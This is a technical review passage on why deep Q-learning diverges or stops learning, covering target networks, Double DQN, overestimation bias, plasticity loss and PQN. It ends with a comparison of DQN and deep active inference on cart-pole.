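In other problems, a target network is enough to prevent divergence. The best known is Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample, in which ordinary off-policy learning diverges even though the correct values are all 0 and the approximator can represent them. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) reports that learning on this example diverged when the target network was refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 updates and converged when it was refreshed less often.

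*Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2022) explains why the outcomes differ. Its version of Baird's example has 14 state-action pairs and 14 weights, so with enough updates between copies, the learner can match every target exactly, as a table would. A learner with too few weights has to compromise between its targets, and that compromise can push the values up. The paper gives a problem with two states, two actions and one weight, in which each copy multiplies the weight by 1.2γ and adds 1. The weight diverges for any discount factor γ above 5/6. Waiting longer between copies doesn't help, because it only brings the weight closer to the same compromise.

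To keep Q-learning stable, Chen and colleagues truncate the target network's values at ±1/(1 − γ). True values never fall outside this range if rewards are between −1 and 1. They prove that Q-learning with a target network and truncation is stable for linear approximators, provided the agent explores enough. Its estimates come within some error of the optimal values, and the size of that error depends on how well the approximator can fit its targets. The proof doesn't cover the 2015 DQN, which uses a nonlinear network and clips the error instead of the value.

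### Why the maximum is too high

Q-learning can overestimate values even without a neural network or unusual data, because its target uses the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose four actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates might be 0.3, −1.1, 0.9 and −0.2. Their average is close to 0, but Q-learning uses the maximum, 0.9, in its target. Over many draws, the maximum averages about 1.03. With 18 actions, as on a full Atari joystick, it averages about 1.82.

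These errors can arise even without randomness in the environment. In their 2016 paper, van Hasselt and colleagues took ten actions that all had the same true value and fitted a separate polynomial to each, using exact values at slightly different sets of states. Each curve was wrong somewhere, and at almost every state at least one was too high, so the maximum of the ten lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials matched the given points better but produced larger overestimates between them.

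Bootstrapping then makes the bias accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.99, if taking the maximum adds 0.1 to the value in every next state, the overestimate *B* satisfies *B* = 0.99 × (*B* + 0.1), which gives *B* = 9.9.

Overestimation changes which action the agent chooses only if the errors differ between actions. In practice they do, and even a small difference can matter. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from an agent trained on Seaquest. The agent's average value was 15, and the average gap between the values of its best and second-best actions was 0.04, so an error of 0.3% of the value can be enough to change its choice.

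### Double DQN

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses two sets of estimates with separate errors. One set selects the best action and the other supplies that action's value. In the example with four actions, the first set might select the third action because it happens to estimate that action's value at 0.9. The second set's estimate for that action is as likely to be too low as too high, so it averages 0. When the actions have different true values, the method can underestimate the highest one, because the selected action isn't always the best.

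Double DQN applies this idea without training another network. The online network selects the action, and the target network evaluates it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\bigl(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\bigr)$$

Suppose the reward is 1 and, for the new stack of frames, the online network's Q-values are 10.2 for "left" and 10.4 for "right", while the target network's are 10.6 and 10.1. DQN uses the target network's highest value, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.6 = 11.49. Double DQN selects "right" using the online network but uses the target network's value for it, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 10.1 = 11.00. This only partly separates selecting an action from estimating its value, because the target network is an old copy of the online network and shares many of its errors. Immediately after the target network is updated, the two networks are identical, so Double DQN computes the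 same target as DQN.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values that DQN predicted with the discounted returns it actually earned. DQN overestimated its returns in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so steeply that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell at the same time. Double DQN was much more stable in both games with the same network, replay memory and settings. They concluded that overestimation, rather than the deadly triad, had caused the instability.

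The effect on scores was large. The figures below are human-normalised scores over the 49 games. "Human starts" means each test began from one of 100 positions in an expert's game.

| Test | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual starts, 5 minutes: median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not tested |
| Usual starts, 5 minutes: mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not tested |
| Human starts, 30 minutes: median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
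| Human starts, 30 minutes: mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The tuned version updates the target network a third as often, so the two networks differ more. It also explores less and uses a single bias term for all the action values, so its extra gain doesn't come only from reducing overestimation.

With the usual starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and both agents scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. The score rose from 233% to 617% of the human score in Road Runner but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede. The largest relative gain was in Double Dunk, from 17% to 397%, but the human tester there scored only 3.1 points more than random play, so 12 extra points were enough. The DQN scores came from earlier publications, and some of the differences in individual games may be due to luck in training. Even so, changing one term in the target raised the median by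 21 percentage points. If an agent with a world model beats the original DQN by a similar margin, that result alone doesn't show that the world model caused the improvement.

### Testing the triad on Atari

Double DQN separates action selection from evaluation, and it also takes the value from an older network than plain Q-learning does. To separate the effects of these two changes, van Hasselt and colleagues' 2018 experiment included a variant they called inverse double Q-learning, which selects the action with the target network but takes the value from the online network. This variant reduces overestimation without keeping the target fixed.

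They tested every combination of the four resulting rules, three lengths of multi-step return, four network sizes and seven forms of replay, for a total of 336 settings. They trained each setting three times on each of 57 games, or about 57,000 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of DQN's usual training, which is too short for top scores but long enough to see whether the values become unstable.

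"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" uses "soft divergence" for any estimate outside the range from −100 to 100, since true values cannot leave that range when rewards are clipped and the discount factor is 0.99. The test is lenient because realistic values are far smaller. For example, an estimate of 90 in Breakout would be far too high but would not count as soft divergence.

| Rule | Network that selects the action | Network that supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
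|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | online | online | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target | online | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | target | target | below 33% |
| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | online | target | about 10% |

Separating action selection from evaluation almost halved the rate of divergence even without a fixed target, and taking the value from the target network reduced it further. Overestimation and the lack of a fixed target therefore both contribute to divergence. The 2016 explanation of the instability in Asterix was incomplete, because Double DQN's stability comes partly from its target network and partly from its lower estimates.

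No run diverged so far that its values became too large for the computer to represent. Estimates often climbed past a million and then came back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second learnable number *u*, so that A has the value *w*(1 + *u*) and B the value *w*(2 + *u*). The values first shoot up and then converge to 0. A deep network has over a million adjustable numbers, which may help explain why its estimates recover when those of a single weight can't. Nobody has proved that they must recover.

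**Multi-step returns** had the largest effect. Instead of bootstrapping after one step, the program adds up the rewards of *n* steps and only then uses an estimate:

$$y = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a} Q(s_n,a)$$

For plain Q-learning, soft divergence fell from 94% of runs with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. The two-state example doesn't account for this drop. With ten steps, 2γ¹⁰ − 1 is still 0.81, so *w* would grow by 8.1% per update, and it would take 69 steps to stop the growth. The accumulation of overestimates is a better candidate. If each maximum adds 0.1, the total bias is 9.9 with one-step targets but only about 0.95 with ten-step targets. The disadvantage of multi-step targets is that they include rewards from the actions the agent actually took, some of them random, so they no longer estimate the value of the best policy. *QGRAPH-BOUNDED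 Q-LEARNING* (Hoppe and Toussaint, 2020) notes that uncorrected multi-step returns work well in practice despite lacking a theoretical justification.

**Prioritised replay** made learning less stable. Tom Schaul and colleagues designed it to reduce the waste in DQN's uniform sampling. It draws each transition with probability proportional to its latest error raised to a power α. A transition with an error of 2 is four times as likely to be drawn as one with an error of 0.5 when α is 1, and 16 times as likely when α is 2. Favouring high-error transitions makes the training data differ more from what the agent encounters, which pushes learning further off-policy. As sampling went from uniform to the strongest prioritisation, the rate of soft divergence rose from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Giving the over-sampled transitions smaller updates partly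 offset the effect. Multi-step returns and prioritised replay both later became parts of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN.

**Larger networks** showed more soft divergence with plain Q-learning, at 67% compared with 53% for small networks. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a larger network can keep different states apart and so should behave more like a table, which never diverges. The 2016 polynomial fits suggest a possible reason, since the more flexible curves also overestimated more between the points they were fitted to. Double Q-learning stayed at about 10% for all network sizes, which fits this explanation.

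Larger networks also produced the best scores, so instability doesn't always mean poor play. Across the settings, runs with unrealistic values tended to score badly, but some plain Q-learning runs played well with values around 1,000, presumably because the values still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. The setting with the highest median score used ten-step returns, a large network, uniform replay and plain Q-learning, with no target network. Long returns can therefore partly replace a target network as a way of keeping the values under control.

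### Recent attempts to control the values

Double DQN left much of the overestimation in place. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that it still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all but Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's agent trains two Q-functions on different minibatches, and each evaluates the actions that the other selects. The two share every layer except the last. Overestimation fell in 42 of the 57 games, and the agent outperformed Double DQN in 47. Its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the normalised scores, was 31% higher. The new agent updates half as often as Double DQN, but Double DQN didn't improve when given the same schedule.

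Making the two functions more separate reduced overestimation but didn't improve play. With entirely separate networks, the agent often underestimated, and its gain over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay memory lowered the estimates again and hurt the scores substantially. Sharing layers and data leaves the two functions with correlated errors but also helps them learn, so removing all the bias can make the agent play worse.

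The 2026 paper by Nagarajan and colleagues takes a different approach, in which an update for one action also moves the values of the others. They add a final layer that takes the network's outputs *z* and adds a multiple *k* of their mean to each:

$$Q(s,a) = z_a + k\,\bar{z}$$

If the outputs are 3 and 1 and *k* is 2, the mean is 2, so the layer adds 4 to each output and the Q-values are 7 and 5. The network can represent large values with small outputs, and raising one output raises all the Q-values. The layer has no weights of its own. DQN overestimated in all 57 games, and the layer reduced the overestimation in every one. With *k* equal to the number of actions, the agent reached DQN's best interquartile mean within 40% of the training time. The layer may help because spreading an error over all the actions keeps a single action's value from rising sharply and becoming the maximum,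 but Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism.

Dueling DQN, a 2016 design with a separate branch for the value that all actions in a state share, originally outperformed DQN. In their experiments, it no longer did so when both used the Adam optimiser and a plain squared loss. Part of a published lead over DQN can therefore come from the optimiser used for the baseline.

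Other methods limit the values directly. Hoppe and Toussaint trained small networks on every possible selection from four stored transitions. Between runs, the estimates varied most for transitions that led into endless loops and hardly at all for those that ended an episode, where the target is just the reward. Hoppe and Toussaint then used chains of stored transitions to compute a minimum for each value and kept the targets from falling below it. They tested this on an algorithm related to DQN that handles continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm.

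Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, cap the targets and describe another source of inflated values. Suppose an agent moves left and earns a reward. The update raises the value of "left" in that state and, because the next screen looks almost the same, in the next state too. The maximum over actions in the next state then tends to select "left" again, which raises the target for the next update. If the program keeps replaying this transition, the value climbs towards *r*/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99. This loop alone would therefore never take a value past the 2018 threshold for soft divergence, however wrong the value became.

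Their agent breaks the loop by excluding the rewarded action when it takes the maximum over the next state's actions. It also trains several networks that evaluate one another's choices, caps the targets using returns from greedy play, and resets layers whose weights have become unbalanced, a problem related to networks losing their ability to learn. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of experience each, its interquartile mean score was 1.070 (1 is human level), compared with 1.045 for BBF, a strong descendant of DQN. Its median was also higher, at 1.045 compared with 0.917, but its mean was lower, at 1.799 compared with 2.247.

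The evidence for the loop itself is weaker than these scores might suggest. When Chen and colleagues removed the ban on repeating a rewarded action, performance clearly dropped in only one of the four games tested, Alien. In the other three, the agent did about as well without the ban, and sometimes slightly better. Larger ensembles helped more consistently, so much of the agent's strength may come from averaging several networks.

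## Networks that stop learning, and training without a target network

An agent whose Q-values stay in a realistic range can still stop improving. After long training, or after many updates on little data, a Q-network may lose much of its ability to fit new targets. Researchers call this plasticity loss, and it need not be permanent. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, define a network as having lost plasticity if it can't optimise its objective as well as a randomly initialised network could.

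This problem makes it harder to improve DQN's sample efficiency. An obvious way to learn more from each agent step is to raise the replay ratio, the number of updates per step. DQN normally makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, and its scores fall when the ratio is much higher.

### Early data and resets

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that networks can stop learning because they tend to overfit the agent's first experiences at the expense of later ones. They tested this by training a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic (SAC), a relative of DQN for continuous actions that trains a separate policy network alongside its Q-networks. After the agent had collected 100 transitions, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered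 after almost a million new transitions.

In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly. A new agent given the failed agent's replay memory improved quickly. The memory therefore held enough information for a good policy, but the old network could not use it.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to reinitialise the last layers of the network periodically while keeping the replay memory. On Atari, they reset the final layer of SPR, a descendant of DQN that also learns to predict its own future features, every 20,000 steps. Over 26 games with 100,000 steps each and 20 runs per game, the interquartile mean rose from 0.380 to 0.478 of the human score, and the mean from 0.578 to 0.911. Emptying the memory as well seriously harmed performance. They suggest that the memory serves as a model of the world that survives the reset, much as Lin had argued in 1992.

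How much resets help depends on the settings. They improved SPR by over 40% at four updates per step. At SPR's default of two updates per step, they improved it by up to 40% with 20-step returns but not at all with three-step returns. BBF, the strong DQN descendant mentioned above, also relies on resets.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the first experiment on a simpler task and reached a different conclusion. They collected 1,000 random transitions and made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. More updates delayed later learning but didn't always prevent it. The Q-values grew enormously, even for the states and actions in the data, where an overfitted network would have been accurate. Hussing and colleagues suspect that the growth starts with overestimated values for actions missing from the data and is then amplified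 by the Adam optimiser, which carries momentum over from past updates.

Rescaling the features entering the last layer to a length of 1 kept the value estimates reasonable, and the agent began to learn immediately after 100,000 early updates. On a suite of control tasks, this agent did about as well with 8 updates per step as an ordinary agent with resets did with 32.

Resets discard inflated values along with overfitted ones, so their success doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Nikishin and colleagues themselves show a run in which the values diverged and resets allowed the agent to recover. At least part of the primacy bias therefore seems to be the old divergence problem, brought back by a high replay ratio.

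### Dormant units and shrinking features

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside DQN's network for units that had stopped responding. They gave unit *i* in a layer of *H* units a score:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the unit's output for input *x*, so the score is the unit's average output divided by the layer's mean. If four units have average outputs of 2, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the layer's mean is 1, and the last unit, with a score of 0.1, counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1. At a threshold of 0, only units that always output 0 count as dormant. A unit that outputs 0 passes back no gradient, so one that does so for every screen gets no updates of its own and tends to stay at 0.

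The share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN trained. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier, first with fixed labels and then with labels shuffled from time to time. The share fell with fixed labels but rose with shuffled ones, jumping at each shuffle. It still rose when they trained agents on a fixed set of recorded Atari play, where the screens no longer changed with the agent's behaviour. When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with fixed random ones, the share fell. The moving targets therefore appear to be the main cause.

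ReDo, a remedy for dormant units, periodically gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to 0, which leaves the network's output almost unchanged. The tests covered 17 games with five runs each, at replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. At the higher ratios, DQN's performance collapsed without ReDo and improved with it. At a ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed resetting a whole layer. These runs lasted 10 million frames, a twentieth of DQN's usual training, so they provide little evidence about the full-length agent.

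How dormant units hurt the agent is less clear. Removing them during training made no difference to its play, so their presence does no harm. A shortage of working units doesn't fully explain the problem either. Networks with layers up to four times as wide had a similar share of dormant units, and therefore many more active ones, but scored only slightly better. The new units may help mainly because they can still learn.

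A network can also lose capacity while its units stay active. DQN's last hidden layer computes 512 numbers, called features, for each screen. Their effective rank is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe how they vary between screens. If all 512 rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the output layer can distinguish screens only along a single scale. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that bootstrapping lowers this rank, even with four times as much recorded Atari data, and that low rank correlates with poor play. The paper doesn't present low rank as the only problem in deep Q-learning.

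### Large targets and conflicting explanations

Lyle and colleagues describe another reason networks stop learning, which applies even when the targets don't move. They studied a DQN agent that sees a random image at each step and earns a reward of 1 for naming its class. The next image doesn't depend on the answer, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the right answer is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 and every wrong answer is worth 99. The network has to represent a difference of 1 on top of a constant of about 100, and it uses much of its feature capacity to encode the constant.

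To isolate the effect, they trained networks to map images of handwritten digits to random numbers plus a fixed offset, then gave them new numbers to fit. The larger the offset in the first task, the worse the networks learned the second, even though the targets in the first task had never changed. Having the DQN agent predict probabilities over a grid of possible values seemed to solve the problem. A target of 9.3, for example, becomes a probability of 0.7 on 9 and 0.3 on 10.

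Lyle and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms cause plasticity loss, so fixing one leaves the others in place. These mechanisms are hard to separate in DQN because the targets move and grow as the agent improves.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that ReDo often resets the wrong units in newer networks, because a unit with a small output may still be learning. They select units by the size of their gradients instead. Chen and colleagues (2026) point to a few weights in each layer that grow far larger than the rest when an agent reuses its data heavily.

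*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory that attributes plasticity loss to two mechanisms, a loss of rank and a loss of gradient. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that many measures correlate with plasticity loss but that nobody has clearly identified its causes.

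Combining remedies doesn't always help either. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with noisy observations. At every noise level they tested, resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs. In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because their value estimates diverged, as Hussing and colleagues would predict.

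### Why good cart-pole policies collapse

In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns 1 per step until the pole falls or the episode reaches its step limit (200 in one common version). DQN often gets close to the maximum score and then drops back to a low one. According to *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), DQN never settles on a perfect policy and keeps dropping the pole at a constant rate.

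Researchers usually call this decline catastrophic forgetting, and DQN can forget a task after training on another. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026), a DQN agent averaged 404 points by the end of its training under Jupiter's gravity. After further training under Earth's gravity, it scored 75 under Jupiter's. But forgetting an earlier task doesn't explain why an agent gets worse when the task stays the same.

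One proposed explanation is that an agent collects less varied data once it succeeds. An agent that balances well sees almost only upright poles, so its network gradually loses the values it learned for tilted ones. When the pole does tilt, the agent handles it badly, and training on these new failures can destabilize the policy further. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) supports this explanation. Its agent, whose weights retain older learning for longer, stayed stable on cart-pole where ordinary agents didn't, though the paper reports only three runs per agent.

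*NFQ2.0* (2025) suggests that narrow data can't be the only reason agents get worse during training. It revisits Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration, which trains on all its past steps. All five runs still got noticeably worse, typically after about 200 episodes. Yet a policy trained afterwards on the complete record of 500 episodes was the most stable of all. As in the experiment with the failed agent's memory, the data were good enough, but something went wrong during learning.

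A further explanation is that DQN learns values, and more accurate value estimates can give a worse policy, as *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) points out. Suppose pushing left is worth 10 and pushing right is worth 9.9. An agent that estimates these values as 12 and 11 correctly pushes left, while an agent with the much closer estimates of 9.8 and 9.95 pushes right. In cart-pole, one push seldom matters much, so small errors can easily change which action is ranked higher.

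The update rule may also contribute. DQN treats its target as a constant, although the target depends on the network. *Full Gradient DQN Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes this dependence into account. In the two-state example from the previous section, its rule would shrink *w* by 9.6% per update instead of increasing it by 9.8%. On cart-pole with a limit of 200, the full-gradient agent averaged about 175 after 1,000 episodes, compared with 50 to 75 for DQN. However, this DQN baseline is weak, since the DQN agent in the gravity experiment averaged 404.

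None of these experiments establishes the cause. Whatever it is, DQN's cart-pole score depends on when researchers measure it. The 2015 agent kept the weights that had scored best in testing, and researchers who use the final weights instead may measure DQN just after a collapse.

### PQN: no target network and no large replay memory

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, removed the replay buffer and target network that had stabilised DQN. Their parallelised Q-network (PQN) instead relies on layer normalisation and many copies of the game running at once.

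Layer normalisation subtracts the layer's mean from each unit's output and divides by the standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and outputs ten times as large become the same values. The Q-values can then become very large only if the weights after the normalised layer grow very large.

The two-state example shows how this helps. Let *x* be how strongly the current estimate responds to a change in a weight, and *x′* how strongly the next state's value responds. Updates push the weight away from its correct value if the following quantity is positive:

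$$\gamma\, x' x - x^2$$

In the example *x* is 1 and *x′* is 2, which gives 0.98. Off-policy data cause trouble because nothing limits *x′* relative to *x*. In the network that Gallici and colleagues analyse, normalisation limits the length of the feature vector to 1, so *x′* can't exceed 1 for the final layer's weights, whatever the data. The worst case is then about 0.245, the maximum of 0.99*x* − *x*². A small penalty that pulls the weights towards 0 cancels this remainder. The dangers from the earlier layers and from nonlinearity shrink as the normalised layer gets wider. Gallici and colleagues prove that with the penalty and a wide enough layer, learning converges without a target network, even from off-policy data.

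The proof doesn't fully cover the agent that played Atari. It assumes smooth activation functions, but *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), a follow-up, describes PQN's network as using the same kind of activation function as DQN's, which has a sharp corner at 0. Gallici and colleagues also used the penalty only on Baird's counterexample, where most of the stabilising effect came from normalisation. Even if training converges, the learned values may be inaccurate. Normalisation also doesn't always preserve plasticity. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), image classifiers with layer normalisation still lost plasticity on two sequences of tasks.

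On Atari, PQN runs 128 copies of a game for 32 steps each, which yields 4,096 transitions. It trains on them twice, in minibatches of 128, and discards them. Because the copies are at different points in the game, their data are varied without a large memory, and they all come from recent behaviour. Each target mixes the next state's estimate with the return *R* calculated for the next step:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\,\bigl[\lambda R_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)\bigr]$$

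With λ at 0.65, a reward of 1, a next return of 12 and a highest estimated value of 10 in the next state, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 10) = 12.19. PQN performed much worse with λ set to 0, which gives DQN's one-step target. This fits van Hasselt and colleagues' results with ten-step returns.

The main comparison was with Rainbow. The scores are human-normalised percentages.

| | PQN | Rainbow |
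|---|---|---|
| Frames per game | 400 million | 200 million |
| Training time per game | 2 hours | 100 hours |
| Updates | 1.4 million | 12.5 million |
| Median, 57 games | 245 | 230 |
| Mean, 57 games | 1,440 | 1,461 |
| Games above human level | 40 | 43 |

PQN reached about the same level in a fiftieth of the time. In Pong it scored 20 in under four minutes, compared with almost six hours for CleanRL's DQN. Much of the speed comes from running in parallel on a graphics processor. When Gallici and colleagues added a standard memory of a million transitions, PQN reached the same final score but took about six times as long.

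PQN needed twice as many frames as Rainbow, though. On a sample of ten games, PQN scored 191 after 200 million frames, and Rainbow scored 239. In a stricter set-up, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action and the agent gets no signal when it loses a life, PQN needed 800 million frames to overtake Rainbow. PQN explores by the epsilon-greedy rule and scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge.

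PQN is therefore a strong baseline when simulation is fast and computing time is the constraint. Most of the agents that researchers compare with DQN aim to learn from few steps, and PQN is a weaker baseline for them than one might expect from its short training time.

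## Cart-pole: DQN against active inference

Cart-pole, the task on which good DQN policies often collapse, was also used early on to compare DQN with active inference. The main comparison is in *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs* (van der Himst and Lanillos, 2020). Its active inference agent outperformed DQN when both received the state of the cart and pole as numbers, and performed about as well as DQN when both received images. But the two agents are so similar that it takes some algebra to see what the experiment compared.

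### The task

The state in CartPole-v1 is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle changes. At each step, the agent takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right. According to the Farama Foundation's official description, *Cart Pole*, all four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The highest possible score is therefore 500, and the official threshold for success is an average of 475. An agent that pushes at random scores about 20 to 25, according to *Emergent Models* (2026).

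The agent gets a reward of 1 whether the pole is upright or about to fall, so it has to learn to balance from the way episodes end. With a discount factor of 0.99, balancing forever has a return of 100, while the last step before a fall has a return of only 1. Bootstrapping gradually propagates this difference back to the states that led to the fall.

### Free energy, term by term

An active inference agent works with two sets of probabilities. Those written *q* are its current beliefs and its policy, and those written *p* come from its model of the environment and of its own behaviour. The agent keeps the two close by minimising its variational free energy, which for an observation *o*, a hidden state *s* and an action *a* has three terms:

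$$F = -\mathbb{E}_{q(s_t)}\left[\ln p(o_t|s_t)\right] + D_{KL}\left[q(s_t)\,\|\,p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s_t)}\, D_{KL}\left[q(a_t|s_t)\,\|\,p(a_t|s_t)\right]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the policy gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each while the model predicts 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

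Van der Himst and Lanillos use neural networks for all of these distributions. In the version that takes images as input, two of the networks are the encoder and decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder compresses an image into a short probabilistic code, which serves as the hidden state, and the decoder reconstructs the image from that code.

| Term | What makes it large | Networks that compute it |
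|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The decoder can't rebuild the last four frames from the code | Encoder and decoder |
| State prediction | The code differs from the one predicted from the previous code and action | Encoder and transition network |
| Action prediction | The policy differs from how the agent expects itself to act | Policy network and value network |

The encoder represents the four frames as 32 averages and 32 variances. In the second term, van der Himst and Lanillos replace the divergence with the squared difference between the encoder's averages and the transition network's prediction. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, object that the two are equivalent only if every variance is 1, which isn't true of the encoder's output, so the agent may not always minimise free energy. When the agent receives the four state numbers directly,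 there is nothing to reconstruct, so the first term drops out.

The third term needs a model of how the agent will act. Active inference assumes that the agent expects itself to favour actions with low expected free energy *G*:

$$p(a|s) = \frac{e^{-\zeta G(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{-\zeta G(s,b)}}$$

The precision ζ sets how strongly the agent favours the better action. Suppose *G* is −10.2 for "left" and −10.0 for "right". With a precision of 1, as in the version with state numbers, the agent expects to push left 55% of the time. With a precision of 12, as in the image version, this rises to 92%.

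The third term equals ζ times the policy's average *G*, minus the policy's entropy, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the policy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. With two actions, it is 0.69 for an even split and 0.06 for a split of 99 to 1, so subtracting it penalizes the agent for becoming certain.

### The two learning targets

In principle, *G* adds up the expected free energy of every future step, which the agent can't compute for every possible plan. Van der Himst and Lanillos solve this by bootstrapping, a method they took from Millidge (2019), in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*. The value network estimates *G* for each action. Here is DQN's target *y*, followed by the active inference agent's target *g*:

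$$y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b;\theta^-)$$

$$g = -r + D + \gamma \sum_b q(b|s')\, G(s',b;\psi^-)$$

*D* is a divergence between the agent's beliefs about the state before and after it takes the observation into account, and ψ⁻ are the weights of a target network. (Active inference agents are supposed to seek information, but *D* as printed penalises it, a problem that returns in the shape-sorting experiments.) DQN seeks high *Q* and the active inference agent seeks low *G*, so the sign of *G* must be reversed to compare their targets. The active inference target then differs from DQN's in two ways. It contains *D*, and it averages over the policy's next actions instead of taking the maximum.

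Suppose the reward is 1 and, in the next state, pushing left is worth 50 and pushing right is worth 52. The corresponding expected free energies are −50 and −52. DQN uses the higher value, so its target is 1 + 0.99 × 52 = 52.48. With a precision of 1, the active inference agent would push right with a probability of 0.88, which gives an average value of 51.76. Without *D*, its target is −(1 + 0.99 × 51.76) = −52.24. This is close to SARSA, except that it averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent took.

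The theory uses surprise, −ln *p*(*o*), in place of reward, where *p*(*o*) is high for observations the agent prefers. Millidge makes *p*(*o*) proportional to $e^{r}$, as do van der Himst and Lanillos, so surprise equals −*r* plus a constant. Preferences can take other forms, such as a target image, but the survey *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) notes that these are hard to match when the observations have many dimensions.

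On cart-pole, an active inference agent could have preferred an upright pole and a centred cart instead of the score. It would then have had feedback at every step on how well it was doing, a clear advantage over DQN. Using the score as the preference avoids that advantage, but it also makes the agent closely resemble a reinforcement learner. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, argue that expected free energy can be treated as a negative value function. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) similarly argues that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function.

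The active inference agent also uses DQN's training procedure. Both agents store up to 65,536 transitions, draw minibatches of 32, and refresh a target network every 25 steps. The active inference agent learns to predict the next state but never uses the predictions to look ahead. It chooses each action with one pass through its networks. Millidge classifies the 2019 design as model-free in his doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). The design is close to an actor-critic method, in which a policy network (the actor) learns with the help of a value network (the critic).

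A comparison with DQN on state numbers can therefore test the separate policy network with its entropy term, the averaged target, the divergence *D*, and any settings that differ. It doesn't show whether planning with a learned model works better than learning values directly, because neither agent plans.

Of these four, the averaged target has the known advantage of reducing the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum. If two actions are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is on average 0.56 too high. An average weighted by the formula for *p*(*a*|*s*), with a precision of 1, is on average 0.36 too high. Double DQN reduces the same bias without active inference.

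### Millidge's test and its ablations

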